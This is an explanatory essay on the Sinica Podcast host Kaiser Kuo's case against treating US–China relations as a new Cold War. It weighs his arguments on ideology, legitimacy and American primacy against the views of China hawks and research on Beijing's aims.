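# Kaiser Kuo's Case Against a New Cold War with China

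## Kaiser Kuo, the Sinica Podcast and the debate over a new Cold War

Kaiser Kuo is a Chinese American writer and musician who hosts the Sinica Podcast, a weekly English-language programme on Chinese current affairs. He persistently criticises how Americans talk about China. Since about 2017, both main US parties have come to treat China as their country's chief rival, and many politicians and commentators now call the rivalry a new Cold War. Kuo argues that this label, and the belief that only one side can win, rest on a misreading of China. His opponents, the "China hawks", reply that the Chinese government's own aims and conduct created the rivalry.

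### Career and podcast

Kuo's knowledge of China comes mostly from living there. His parents' families had fled to Taiwan as supporters of the Kuomintang, the Nationalist party that lost the Chinese civil war. He grew up in the United States, first saw China at 15, in 1981, and earned a political science degree from Berkeley in 1988. The next year he helped found Tang Dynasty, a Chinese heavy metal band. He holds a master's degree in East Asian studies and worked as a technology journalist before moving into public relations. From 2010 to 2016 he was director of international communications at Baidu, China's leading search engine according to Georgetown University's *Kaiser Kuo* profile. His job was to present a large Chinese company to the outside world, which a sceptical reader may count against him.

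Kuo does not claim scholarly authority. In May 2026 his brother Jay interviewed him for a newsletter under a headline that advertised an expert. When Kuo shared the interview with his own readers, he wrote in a note to *I Had Lots of Questions About The China Summit* that he was "NOT, of course, an 'expert.'"

Kuo and the editor Jeremy Goldkorn started the podcast in Beijing in April 2010. According to ChinaFile, their first episode was about Google's decision to pull its search engine out of China. Kuo joined Baidu, Google's main competitor there, shortly afterwards. The early guests were mostly foreign correspondents and other professional China-watchers living in the city. In 2016 a New York start-up called SupChina bought the show, and Kuo moved to the United States to work on it full time. By then he had spent more than 20 years in China, he told his co-hosts in ChinaFile's *The Kaiser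 Kuo Exit Interview* (2016).

SupChina renamed itself The China Project in 2022 and closed in November 2023. It had run short of money and partly blamed politically motivated attacks. Kuo said on Sinica that he restarted the show on February 15, 2024, with the management's blessing. The show has since been an independent podcast and newsletter on Substack, where writers sell subscriptions directly to readers.

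The Center for East Asian Studies at the University of Wisconsin–Madison helped pay for the podcast's restart. In *CEAS Helps Sinica Bring “More Light and Less Heat” to Conversations* (2024), it announced funding for at least a year to cover the gap that The China Project had left, and put the audience at about a million listeners a year. Kuo said that without the centre he might not have been able to bring the show back. He still named it as that year's supporter when he introduced an interview with Jasmine Sun from Beijing.

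Subscribers now seem to pay most of the show's costs. In a July 2026 conversation on China's AI conference, Kuo told listeners that the show was "powered by your subscriptions" and mentioned no university sponsor (Sinica, *Transcript*, 2026). The audio is free, while paying readers get full transcripts and essays. The newsletter has also carried advertising, including a link at the top of a January 2026 issue promoting the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology's MBA. Kuo has a second job as a writer for the World Economic Forum, according to its *Kaiser Kuo* profile, and he takes speaking engagements. NYU Shanghai advertised an event with him on China, the United States and AI in September 2025.

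Kuo has also moved back to Beijing. In March 2024 he was living in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. By August 2026 he was introducing the programme "from my home in Beijing" (Kuo 2026, *Transcript* of an interview with Evan Osnos), and in November he described packing boxes for a new apartment in the city in notes to the *Sinica Podcast*. The move addresses a worry he had voiced on Sinica years before, when he confessed after a four-week return trip to an "imposter syndrome" that had grown with every month away from China. Living in Beijing gives him daily contact with the people he talks about. It also puts him within reach of a government that punishes some kinds of speech, which is relevant to how readers should weigh his comments on Chinese domestic politics.

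### The terms of the dispute

The original Cold War was a military, economic and ideological struggle between the United States and the Soviet Union from about 1947 to 1991. It drew in most of the world, but the two powers never fought each other directly. People who call US–China relations a *new Cold War* claim that they are also a long contest between two whole systems.

Robert Daly, who then directed an institute on US–China relations at the Wilson Center in Washington, set out the cases for and against the "new Cold War" label. In *China and the United States*, Daly (2022) gives two common reasons for rejecting it. The first is that China is a great trading nation with a vast consumer market, whereas the Soviet Union was only a military power, so the old Cold War strategy may not work. The second is that the American and Chinese economies depend on each other, while the American and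 Soviet economies had few ties. Daly adds that loose talk of war builds support for bigger military budgets and makes policymakers overlook diplomacy.

He still accepts the label. He points to competition on every continent, an arms race that includes nuclear weapons, and two incompatible theories of how people should live and be governed. Public opinion had also worsened. In 2021, 76 per cent of Americans viewed China negatively, and at least 62 per cent of Chinese viewed the United States negatively. He concludes, "If this isn't a Cold War, the term has no meaning," though a year earlier he had thought the framing dangerous.

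Daly insists that he is describing the relationship, not recommending a policy. A person can agree with his description and still think that basing policy on it would be a mistake. Daly doubts that anyone can win this Cold War and expects it to end only when one or both countries stop seeing the other as a major threat.

A *China hawk* is someone who believes that China's government is a grave threat and that the United States should meet it mainly with pressure, denial and deterrence. Critics often use the term, but it carries no judgement here. Some hawks want to slow China's technological progress and arm Taiwan, while others go further and want the Communist Party to lose power.

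Most hawks define themselves against *engagement*, the policy of widening trade, diplomacy and exchange with China that American presidents followed from the 1970s until the late 2010s. Engagement plainly failed if the goal was to make China democratic, but its record is much better if the goal was to avoid war, enrich both countries and draw China into international institutions. Daly credits it with one lasting effect, a limit on how hostile the two countries can become, because so many people on each side have come to know and like people on the other.

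*Primacy* means the position of the United States as the strongest power, and also the policy of keeping that position. It bears on whether the relationship with China is *zero-sum*, meaning that one side's gain is always the other's loss. Rank is zero-sum because only one country can be first, but both countries can gain from prosperity, public health and a stable climate. So if one person is thinking about rank and another about welfare, they can disagree about whether the United States loses anything when China makes a cheaper battery.

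In a *security dilemma*, one government acts to protect itself, a second sees the action as a threat and responds, and the first takes the response as proof that it was right to worry. Both end up less safe, though neither wanted a fight. Daly's account of the military balance shows how this could happen. China has been expanding its nuclear forces and fortifying islands in the South China Sea, while the United States keeps close to 800 military bases in 70 countries, and each government can call its own conduct defensive.

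Trade can produce the same spiral. In September 2026, Kuo interviewed the political scientists Gloria Xiong and Jessica Chen Weiss, who argue that Beijing learned to exploit chokepoints such as rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics, largely by watching what Washington did to the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. They say Beijing had no master plan to use its hold on these metals as a weapon.

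The right response depends on what is driving the rivalry. Restraint by one government can calm the other if both are frightened and feeding each other's fears, but if one is set on expansion, restraint will encourage it to push further, as hawks expect.

### The turn in US policy

The first Trump administration openly broke with engagement. In its National Security Strategy of December 2017, it classed China and Russia as "revisionist" powers and dismissed the old hope that trade and membership of international bodies would liberalise China. In July 2018 it put a 25 per cent tariff on Chinese goods worth about $34 billion a year, citing forced technology transfer and theft of intellectual property. China retaliated, and within three months American tariffs covered about $250 billion of imports.

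Joe Biden kept the tariffs and described the rivalry in moral terms, calling it in 2021 a contest between democracies and autocracies. His Defense Department called China its "pacing challenge", meaning the country it would plan its budgets and weapons around, and in October 2022 his administration restricted the sale of advanced chips to China. Congress was, if anything, keener to confront China. Daly counted 243 bills on China policy by early 2022. The hawkish turn now had support from both parties. In January 2023, 146 Democrats joined Republicans in the House of Representatives in voting to create a Select Committee on the Strategic Competition between the United States and the Chinese Communist Party, which passed by 365 to 65.

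Beijing had also been hardening its stance, and it started earlier. Daly dates the second Cold War from 2012, when Xi Jinping became leader of the Communist Party. In 2013 the party circulated Document 9, an internal directive that barred people in China from promoting Western constitutional democracy, universal values and Western models of journalism, among other ideas. If the history begins in 2012 instead of 2017, the rivalry looks more like an American response than an American decision.

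Trump's second term brought a fiercer trade fight and then a less predictable thaw. By April 2025 US tariffs on most Chinese goods had reached 145 per cent. China began to require licences for exports of several rare earths, and its magnet exports fell by 74 per cent, according to Kuo's notes on the Xiong and Weiss interview. In October Beijing claimed the right to license some foreign-made products containing Chinese rare earths, under a rule modelled on one Washington had used against Chinese chip buyers. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on October 30 and agreed a one-year truce. China suspended its October rules, and the United States cut some tariffs and shelved an extension of its export blacklist.

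American attitudes had also begun to soften. In late 2025, Kuo and Goldkorn discussed this "vibe shift" and the removal of China hawks from the Trump administration in Sinica's *We Were Right*. In *After the Vibe Shift*, Kuo (2026) found the administration's latest strategy documents more restrained and inward-looking, with less talk of reshaping the world, but did not think they amounted to a dramatic change.

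In May 2026 Trump made a three-day state visit to Beijing. Xi proposed a formula for the relationship, which Kuo translated in his notes on the summit as a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Kurt Campbell, a senior Asia official under Biden, was less comfortable. In a conversation that the Hoover Institution (2026) recorded that week, he said Chinese observers thought the balance of power had moved against the American president. Xi made a state visit to Washington in September.

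As of December 2026, the two presidents deal with each other directly, but many of the measures their countries have taken against each other remain in place. The Busan truce was due to expire in November, the same month China had scheduled a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. American chip controls are four years old. Over the summer, the Trump administration was weighing ways to shut Chinese AI models out of the US market while officials prepared for a first bilateral dialogue on AI. In a speech that Kuo broadcast in November, Evan Feigenbaum of the Carnegie Endowment argued that Washington had come to treat nearly all its dealings with China as security matters, and that technologies with both civilian and military uses make this habit hard to reverse. He expects a fragmented Asia with more room for middle powers, rather than a Cold War split into two blocs.

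### Reading the podcast as evidence

An argument's appearance on Sinica is weak evidence that Kuo holds it. The podcast has published more than 500 episodes, which mostly feature other people's opinions. The newsletter also includes other writers' work. In late October 2026, Sinica's front page carried a history column by James Carter, economic analysis from the consultancy Trivium China and a language column by Andrew Methven, alongside Kuo's own posts.

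His signed essays are the best evidence of his views, since he had time to choose his words. The monologues that open his episodes are the next best. Before the discussion of China's AI conference in July 2026, for example, he remarked that Xi had credited the United States as the birthplace of AI, and thought this notable "given the state of the relationship". He also declined to join in the excitement over whether a new Chinese model had closed the gap with American ones. His two guests' later comments on export controls are not evidence of his views.

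Kuo's interviews need more care as evidence of his own views, because he is a warm host. In that same opening he called Jessica Chen Weiss "my lodestar", which shows his sympathies but doesn't mean he agrees with everything she has written. He often restates a guest's view in his questions to draw it out. When he put it to Evan Osnos of *The New Yorker* that Beijing had become richer, more surveilled and in some sense sadder, he immediately added that he would hesitate to generalise about "sadder".

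The episode notes are in Kuo's voice but mostly summarise the guest's views. *The Rivalry Peril*, by Michael Brenes and Van Jackson, argues that great-power rivalry has become a domestic political project in the United States. Kuo introduced this thesis with the words "their argument is", but it is close enough to his own views that it could easily be quoted as his. Readers could also attribute to him views he doesn't share. In 2018, according to ChinaFile, he had Kurt Campbell on the show to discuss Campbell's critique of engagement, and mistaking the guest's opinions for the host's would make Kuo seem sceptical of that policy.

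## Kuo's case against treating China as a Cold War enemy

Kuo made his case in monologues and essays published between 2021 and 2025. He asks whether the United States and China are in a cold war at all, whether China wants to convert anyone to its system, what gives a government the right to rule, and why Americans react to China's rise as they do. His answers do not all depend on one another, so a reader can reject his account of American psychology and still accept his objections to a particular policy.

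### What counts as a cold war

In a 2021 monologue for The China Project, Kuo recalled joining a video call the previous summer on which China specialists discussed whether a cold war with China had begun. One specialist, whom he admired but did not name, defined a cold war as a situation short of fighting in which hostility to the other is each nation's "primary organizing principle". At the time, Kuo thought that neither society met the definition and that a Democratic victory in November would move the United States further from it. Five months into Biden's presidency, he concluded that the country had moved closer.

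As evidence, Kuo cited Washington's use of China to justify unrelated policies. He quoted Ryan Hass, who had handled China on Barack Obama's National Security Council. Hass likened the country to duct tape that politicians were applying to partisan gridlock, quarrels with Europe and NATO's search for a purpose. Kuo added industrial policy to the list. He also noted that the Biden administration's interim security guidance of March 2021 mentioned China 16 times and Russia five.

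All this shows that China had become a useful argument in Washington, which is far less than organising a society around hostility. The definition also requires hostility on both sides, so Kuo's observations of the United States could not show by themselves that a cold war had begun. This strict definition helps explain why he and Daly disagree about the same relationship. Daly points to an arms race and competition on every continent, but both can exist while most of what each country does has nothing to do with the other.

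### Whether China has a creed to export

The comparison with the Soviet Union implies that China, too, wants to spread a political system. Kuo discussed this in the same 2021 episode with Jessica Chen Weiss and Thomas Pepinsky, a Southeast Asia specialist at Cornell University. Weiss and Pepinsky both objected to Biden's framing of world politics as democracy against autocracy. Pepinsky defined an ideology, for this purpose, as a view of how states should govern themselves combined with a view of how the world should be ordered around that principle. The United States and the Soviet Union each promoted one. Pepinsky reasoned that if China did the same, it should get along best with governments that resemble its own.

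Pepinsky found no such pattern in Southeast Asia. Vietnam has the political system most like China's, yet the two countries fought a war in his lifetime and compete in the South China Sea. Beijing found it easier to work with the Philippines under Rodrigo Duterte, who was not a Marxist-Leninist but shared some of China's regional interests. Pepinsky traced Cambodia's closeness to China to the Khmer empire and its dealings with Vietnamese states, long before either country had a Communist party. He said China offers the region development aid without political conditions.

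These cases are evidence against a Chinese crusade for authoritarianism, but they can't settle the matter. China and the Soviet Union fell out during the original Cold War, yet Moscow still had an ideology to export. Kuo's guests did not describe China as harmless. Pepinsky said Beijing had succeeded in muting criticism in Indonesia, Malaysia and Turkey of its treatment of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in Xinjiang. He considers that treatment genocide. Weiss said China was trying to get the United Nations to give less weight to individual political rights and more to state sovereignty. She called China a "disgruntled stakeholder". Kuo liked the phrase and offered his own version, an activist shareholder who may want to replace the chairman but doesn't want to run the company.

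In *High Stakes* (2025), a Sinica essay adapted from a keynote speech, Kuo contrasts two kinds of national self-regard. Americans, he argues, believe that their values and institutions are valid for everyone. The Chinese are just as immodest, in his view, but see their values as the product of a particular history, which is why they often attach "with Chinese characteristics" to imported ideas. They are happy for foreigners to admire China but feel no duty to convert them. Kuo thinks this makes coexistence easier than it would be if both countries were trying to convert others.

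Kuo concedes that the same outlook could shade into ethnonationalism, and that restoring China to its "rightful place" could mean, and arguably does, making it the dominant power in East Asia, militarily as well as economically. He adds that China's neighbours and some of its non-Han peoples are understandably uneasy about this. The concession matters a great deal for Taiwan, because a government that has no wish to convert foreigners may still use force against people it regards as its own, as Beijing regards the Taiwanese. Kuo's contrast is a good reason to doubt that China wants a world of one-party states, but it doesn't show that Taiwan is safe.

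### Cognitive empathy and the double standard

Kuo reads Chinese intentions through *cognitive empathy*, which means working out how a situation looks to someone else without necessarily approving of their view. In a speech for the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, Kuo (2021) said he preferred the term "informed empathy", because it requires knowing what the other person learned at school, fears and remembers. His main example was the speed of China's modernisation. Someone who started work at the beginning of the reform era, when output per head was below $200 a year, was nearing retirement in a country where it exceeded $10,000. That person might reasonably trust the state more than an American does, and still be touchy about foreign slights.

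Kuo recommends looking at the world from Xi Jinping's point of view, even to people who consider China an enemy, because, he argues, they need to know how an enemy thinks. He also predicts that those who try it may stop seeing China as an enemy. That prediction is much less secure, because the exercise could also persuade them that Xi means what he says about Taiwan.

Understanding why a government acts does not settle how to judge its actions. Robert Daly pressed Kuo on this in an email, and Kuo answered at length in Sinica's *Priority Pluralism*, published in September 2024. Daly shared Kuo's revulsion at parts of American politics but noticed that Kuo did not seem as "implicated or insulted" by China's failures, which Daly found at least as concerning. This made sense to Daly at some levels, but he was not sure it was defensible. Kuo introduced the phrase "double standard" himself, writing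 that he holds the two countries to different standards and owed readers an explanation.

The explanation is mostly historical. Americans have had nearly 250 years to get used to elections and a free press, while China had no lasting tradition of independent courts, separated powers or open public debate. Kuo makes allowances for China because liberal habits take time to form, though he told Daly "that can't go on forever". He also feels freer to criticise his own country than someone else's, and thinks hypocrisy weakens criticism.

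Kuo can compare Trump to any dictator without worrying about his safety, but he admits that he is "more circumspect" about China and its leaders, and that he is "not especially courageous". He wrote this before he returned to Beijing, so his silence on a Chinese abuse since then is poor evidence that he approves of it or thinks it minor.

His answer rests on a general principle, *priority pluralism*. Kuo believes nearly all societies want the same things, including prosperity, security, freedom, health, education and equality. These ends can conflict, and societies may legitimately rank them differently according to their history and circumstances. He places the idea close to that of the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued that human values are many but finite, and denied that this made him a relativist. But Kuo holds that no history excuses Hitler or Pol Pot, and he treats deliberate mass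 murder as an atrocity without equal. He says in a footnote that he leaves Xi off his list of inexcusable leaders.

By this principle, it made sense for China's leaders to put poverty relief, stability and education ahead of civil and political rights, given where the country was less than 50 years ago. Kuo says he probably would not choose the same order himself. He also admits that he cannot tell whether suppressing speech helped to reduce poverty. If China could have grown just as fast with a freer press, ranking prosperity first does not justify censorship.

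Priority pluralism also needs an account of who ranks the priorities. Kuo speaks of societies setting them, but in China the party sets them and restricts public argument about them. The ranking may well be popular, but outsiders can't be sure because people who would rank things differently cannot organise or campaign.

### The legitimacy barrier

Kuo extended the argument from values to the Communist Party's right to rule in Sinica's *The Legitimacy Barrier*, published in February 2025. It opens with a 2019 lunch where a senior American diplomat asked him whether he considered the Party's rule legitimate. He hesitated and said yes, then learned that this was the answer she needed to hear before joining a group he was organising to influence China policy.

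Kuo argues that Americans mostly recognise *procedural legitimacy*, the right to rule that comes from winning fair elections and governing within the law. China's leaders rely more on *performance legitimacy*, which comes from delivering growth, order and national recovery. Kuo notes that neither country relies on one kind alone. Franklin Roosevelt won loyalty through economic recovery as well as elections, and China has experimented with village elections and public consultation. He also sees a weakness in performance legitimacy, since a government must keep delivering results to retain it.

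Kuo argues that withholding legitimacy from China's government can feed a security dilemma. An American official who regards that government as illegitimate will tend to interpret its actions as attempts to stay in power or extend control, a habit the political scientist Iza Ding calls "authoritarian teleology". A new weapon or development bank looks more sinister than it would coming from a democracy, and Chinese assurances seem worthless. Washington responds with broad restrictions. Chinese officials then conclude that the United States objects to their government's existence, not just its conduct, so they turn to nationalism and build their own institutions. Americans take this as confirmation of their suspicions.

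The mechanism is plausible, and Kuo gives examples, such as Americans who dismissed China's early success in containing Covid-19 as authoritarian overreach. But he does not separate the effect of doubts about legitimacy from that of China's growing power. Vietnam is also a one-party Communist state, yet Pepinsky expected its partnership with the United States to strengthen. Washington can evidently work with a government whose system it dislikes when that government is weaker and shares its worries. Doubts about legitimacy probably worsen the rivalry with China without being its main cause.

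Readers raised a different objection in the comments under the essay. Kuo and gedawei, a regular critic, argued about Taiwan, Japan and South Korea, which have prospered under elected governments. Gedawei asked whether Kuo was content that nobody in China could openly argue for elections. Kuo said he was not, and would prefer a more participatory system there. But he doubted that small places with particular histories prove what a country of China's size could do, and thought that calling its government illegitimate only delays democracy. Another commenter, Stevan Harrell, doubted the argument from size and observed that Taiwan's government can now claim both kinds of legitimacy, which most people would consider better than one. Kuo's strongest point survives these objections. Someone can think that China would be better off as a democracy and still negotiate with its present government as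 the one entitled to sign agreements for the country.

### *The Great Reckoning* and a reply

By late 2025 Kuo had moved from describing American misunderstandings of China to explaining them. His October essay for The Ideas Letter, *The Great Reckoning*, explains American hostility largely as a reaction to losing primacy. Americans grew up expecting to be first in technology, wealth and military power. They also assumed that a dynamic market economy needed democracy and that social media would free people living under autocrats. China's success upset these beliefs, and Kuo thinks Americans responded with denial and overreaction.

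He supports the claim of success with figures on a very large scale:

- Nearly 800 million people have left extreme poverty since the early 1980s, about three-quarters of the global reduction.
- Life expectancy rose from 33 in 1960 to 78 in 2023, close to the American figure of 78.4.
- Income per head grew from a few hundred dollars in the late 1970s to over $13,000.
- China has more than half of the world's installed solar and wind capacity, and produces about 30 per cent of its emissions.

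The life expectancy comparison exaggerates the gain because in 1960 China was in the middle of the famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward. The rest of China's record is still remarkable.

Kuo calls part of the American reaction racial. He compares white Americans' fear of losing their privileged position at home with the country's fear of losing its position abroad, and describes the move towards a new Cold War as an "irrational response" to that loss abroad. He says race is only one of several factors, and traces the American crisis of confidence to the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the 2008 financial crash and political polarisation, not to China. He also leaves out the usual list of Chinese abuses because he thinks people recite it to avoid an honest comparison.

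*The Great Reckoning* is bolder than Kuo's earlier writing. When Kyle Chan argued in the *New York Times* that the balance of power was shifting towards China, Kuo cautioned on Sinica against overstating the "coherence or inevitability" of China's rise. In the essay, he says he had been tempering big claims for too long and now sees more danger in saying too little.

Stefan Messingschlager (2025), in *Scale Is Not a System*, accepted that a reckoning was due but objected to Kuo's approach. His most damaging criticism is that if critics of China are merely anxious about status, nobody has to answer what they say about human rights or dependence on Chinese suppliers. He points out that a person can worry about a supply chain without civilisational panic. Kuo's earlier concession supports this point, since China's neighbours are also uneasy and have no global primacy to lose.

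Messingschlager also questions what Kuo's numbers measure. A solar farm cuts emissions only if the grid can take its power, which depends on storage, transmission and trading between provinces. China has also kept approving coal plants while it builds renewables. A government whose legitimacy depends on performance needs accurate information about its results, but censorship and the punishment of dissenting experts make errors harder to spot. On this view, elections, courts and a free press help a country keep performing well.

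Kuo had already disclaimed the view that authoritarian systems are superior, so the two are closer on that point than the exchange might suggest. They still disagree about motives. According to King's College London's *Kaiser Kuo's challenge to the Western mindset* (2025), Kuo told an audience there that the essay was a psychological reckoning, not a policy paper, and described himself as still a liberal, but one in flux. This clarifies his aim, but a psychological explanation of hostility to China cannot show that the hostility is mistaken.

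### Costs at home

Kuo has a stronger case when he argues that fear of China leads Americans to hurt themselves. On May 28, 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with Communist Party connections or in "critical fields", as Ambrose (2025) reported in *US to ‘Aggressively Revoke’ Visas Held by Chinese Students*. Within hours, Kuo (2025) asked in *An Own-Goal of Historic Proportions* what a connection to the party meant. Millions of students join the Communist Youth League by default, and many have parents who work for the state.

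Kuo expected Beijing to condemn the policy publicly but celebrate it privately, since it had worried for years about losing talented people to the United States. He cited Qian Xuesen, the rocket scientist whom the United States drove out in the 1950s and who went on to lead China's missile programme. He also expected universities to lose fees and researchers, and the two societies to lose one of their few remaining sources of personal trust. He insisted that the policy was foolish even if the two countries are in strategic competition.

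A hawk could therefore accept Kuo's objection to revoking Chinese student visas more easily than the rest of his case. Robert Daly, who thinks a cold war is under way, said that Washington seemed to be treating the world's largest talent pool as "a despised class" (Connecticut Public, *China observer Robert Daly discusses U.S. plans to revoke Chinese student visas*, 2025). Kuo did not examine any espionage cases, so he overreached in claiming that no serious person believed the policy was about security. Rubio's announcement did not hold for long. By June 11 Trump was saying that Chinese students were welcome (UCI School of Social Sciences, *Rubio vowed to revoke Chinese student visas*, 2025). About three months after the announcement, Trump spoke of admitting 600,000, more than double the number then enrolled (Minding the Campus, *Trump’s China Pivot Hurts America in Every Way*).

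Kuo relies on guests for the history behind such episodes. He introduced Sinica's *Daniel Bessner on American Primacy, Cold War Liberalism, and the China Challenge* as a conversation about how Americans came to see their dominance as natural and morally necessary, and how anxiety about decline distorts their view of China. Michael Brenes and Van Jackson extend the argument to domestic spending. When Kuo (2026) interviewed them about *The Rivalry Peril*, he summarised their view that rivalry makes military budgets easy to pass and other public investment hard, so defence becomes the default way to create jobs, though an inefficient one. They call this "national security Keynesianism", after John Maynard Keynes, the economist who favoured public spending in slumps. Kuo said he had adopted the term.

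### From programme to reckoning

Kuo sets out his fullest policy programme in Sinica's *Dear President-Elect Harris* (2024), an open letter. He published it in August but dated it the day after the presidential election, which Kamala Harris lost. He asks her to consider what the United States wants from China, and suggests that the embarrassing answer is a prosperous country that stays comfortably behind and follows American rules. He urges her to reject zero-sum thinking and to reverse *securitization*, the treatment of more and more subjects as matters of national security. He argues that when one government broadens its definition of security, it prompts the other to do the same.

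Many of Kuo's more than 40 recommendations would leave American commitments unchanged. He wants the United States to keep selling defensive arms to Taiwan, oppose unilateral changes by either side, and preserve "strategic ambiguity", which means not saying whether it would fight for the island. He also wants regular low-key meetings between officials at several levels and more crisis lines between the American and Chinese militaries, tested routinely. On human rights, he prefers targeted diplomacy to public denunciation.

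Other proposals involve real concessions. The United States would cut tariffs on Chinese green technology, narrow its export controls and let NASA work with China on some projects. It would also run fewer freedom-of-navigation patrols in the South China Sea if Beijing agreed to a code of conduct with its neighbours and kept to it. That last offer is a sensible way to test whether Beijing would respond to American restraint with its own, because Washington could withdraw it. The Taiwan proposals include no such test. One reader replied that Washington and Taipei are already comfortable with the status quo and that Beijing is the one determined to change it. Kuo's programme could make an accidental war less likely, but it would do less to stop China from starting one deliberately.

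Fourteen months later, in *The Great Reckoning*, Kuo asked what policies should follow from recognising China's achievements and answered, "I don't pretend to know." He did not withdraw his earlier proposals, but argued that Americans had to see China clearly before they could think about policy. In the letter, too, he had said he had no obvious qualifications for giving such advice. Yet not offering policies in the essay leaves a gap in his case, because recognising how capable China has become does not by itself favour accommodation. A hawk can accept every figure in the essay and conclude that such a strong rival calls for more deterrence.

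## The hawks' case and the evidence on China's aims

Hawks want more deterrence because they think China's newly powerful government is dangerous, regardless of how Americans feel about their own decline. They point to its one-party rule, unresolved territorial claims and deep resentment of American leadership.

### The threat as hawks describe it

China spends almost $300 billion a year on defence and is rapidly adding nuclear warheads. The United States spent $810 billion in 2023, but it has commitments all over the world, while China can concentrate its forces near home. *What Does China Want?*, a Pekingnology newsletter post that defends a fairly benign reading of Beijing's aims, gives these same figures, so the build-up itself is not in dispute.

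Miles Yu, director of the China Center at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, draws the most alarming conclusion about China's aims. In *The Dangerous Myth of US-China Cold War Tensions*, he argues that Beijing is preparing for a hot war, so the two countries are not in a cold one. He says the original Cold War stayed cold because both sides accepted that a nuclear exchange would destroy them. He believes China's leaders never accepted this and think Americans are too afraid of casualties to fight. He points to daily incursions near Taiwan, aggression against India, and harassment of Japan and the Philippines. But his evidence on nuclear deterrence is Mao's quarrel with Moscow in the 1950s and 1960s, which is a poor guide to what Xi Jinping believes.

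Yu accepts the common objection that economic interdependence makes the Cold War label wrong, but he thinks the interdependence is the problem because it gives the Communist Party access to capital, technology and markets that the Soviet Union never had.

In Asia Times, Denny Roy of the East-West Center in Honolulu gives a more careful account of China's conduct. China has built military bases on artificial islands, put military infrastructure near the Indian border, sent government vessels around the Japanese-held Senkaku Islands and increased its military pressure on Taiwan. It punished Australia economically for requesting an investigation into the origins of Covid-19. It works with Russia against American policy around the world, and it has imprisoned huge numbers of Uyghurs on flimsy grounds. Roy thinks most of China's neighbours have little reason to fear conquest but are in danger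 of "Finlandization", in which Beijing gains a veto over their policies. The term comes from Finland's deference to the Soviet Union.

Roy also explains how insecurity at home can produce aggression abroad. Mao entered the Korean War in 1950 partly because he feared his new government would not survive the political pressure of an American ally on its border. More recently, China has built infrastructure in disputed parts of Bhutan, which Roy interprets as punishing Bhutan for sheltering Tibetan refugees. This is a good reason not to be reassured that Chinese leaders care most about domestic stability.

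Rush Doshi, who was deputy senior director for China and Taiwan on Biden's National Security Council, argues that this conduct follows a plan. For his book *The Long Game* (2021), he collected Party congress reports, leaders' memoirs and internal speeches and ranked them by authority, according to geopolx's profile *Rush Doshi*. He concluded that Beijing had pursued a deliberate strategy, in stages, under three leaders and over three decades, to "displace the United States as world leader". He applies the same reading to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of overseas infrastructure. *The Elusive Consensus* (Lin and Ralston, 2026) quotes him calling some of its port purchases "very clearly strategically motivated".

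Doshi's finding is compatible with Xiong and Weiss's account of China as more reactive on rare earths, because a country can have a long-term goal and still improvise a good deal.

### Winning the contest or managing it

Hawks who agree about the threat can still want very different policies. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and Mike Gallagher, the Republican who chaired the House Select Committee until spring 2024, want to win. In their *Foreign Affairs* essay *No Substitute for Victory* (2024), they credit Biden with strengthening alliances and restricting China's access to technology, but accuse his administration of putting a short-term thaw ahead of long-term victory over the "malevolent strategy" of China's leaders. They believe Beijing wants "to disintegrate the West and usher in an antidemocratic order", a line that *How Does the U.S.-China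 'Cold War' End?* (2024) quotes.

According to ChinaTalk's *What's the Endgame for US-China?*, Pottinger and Gallagher define victory as China's rulers giving up trying to prevail over the United States and its friends, and the Chinese people exploring forms of government that do not rely on repression. The second condition goes beyond a change of policy and comes close to regime change. When the columnist Fareed Zakaria called a hawkish strategy a big mistake, Pottinger and Gallagher answered in *The high cost of failing to contain China* (2024) that he had laid out the risks of countering China without accounting for the harm of failing to do so. It is fair to ask Kuo to account for that harm too.

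Yu goes further and wants full decoupling from supply chains that the Party controls, along with moral and diplomatic support for Chinese citizens who seek regime change. He believes the United States must fight a cold war now or a hot one later.

Doshi rejects the goal of victory, although few people have done more to document Beijing's ambitions. In *What Does America Want From China?*, an exchange with Pottinger and Gallagher, he calls their approach a bad bet. It would have the United States stop managing the competition, confront China without limits and wait for the Party to collapse. He warns that this risks "runaway escalation".

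The split limits Kuo's argument about legitimacy. A Chinese official who suspects Americans of wanting the Party gone would be right about Yu but not about Doshi. Kuo's criticism of hawks who deny the Chinese government's right to exist therefore does not apply to those who would negotiate with it indefinitely from a position of strength.

### What China wants

*What Does China Want?* (2025), a paper in *International Security*, tested the belief that China seeks to replace the United States. Kang, Wong and Chan drew on about 12,000 articles and hundreds of speeches, and used computer-assisted text analysis on the Party newspaper *People's Daily*, the Party policy magazine *Qiushi* and speeches by senior officials. They focused on three phrases: "struggle", "rise of the East, decline of the West" and "no intention to replace the United States". They concluded that China is a status quo power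 whose aims are clear, long-standing and limited, and that its leaders worry more about staying in power than about expanding.

Their 2025 *Foreign Affairs* essay, *What China Doesn't Want*, gives some of the counts. The phrase about the rising East that hawks often quote had appeared in only 32 *People's Daily* articles. Xi mentioned the United States in 176 speeches between 2012 and 2024, and the dominant theme was cooperation. The authors also closely read 290 speeches by Xi and his foreign ministers and found no stated wish for China to be a hegemon that sets global rules alone.

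Their historical evidence is stronger, because it concerns what governments did. The Qing dynasty ruled about 13 million square kilometres at its height, and China today covers 9.42 million. Beijing does not claim most of the lost territory, which now lies in Mongolia, Russia and Central Asia. It gave up land to North Korea in the 1960s and signed border treaties with Vietnam in 1999 and 2000. Its claim to Taiwan predates the island's chip factories by generations, and the Nationalists drew the line that marks its claims in the South China Sea before the Communists took power. So China's claims have not grown much with its strength, contrary to what many theories of rising powers would predict.

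When Kuo (2025) interviewed the paper's authors, he told listeners that his own thinking was close to that of earlier guests who had described China as mainly defensive or only selectively revisionist. He also said that American hawks "project onto China from their own experience". But he described the paper's finding a little more cautiously than its authors had, saying that China was "primarily" but "not exclusively" a status quo power.

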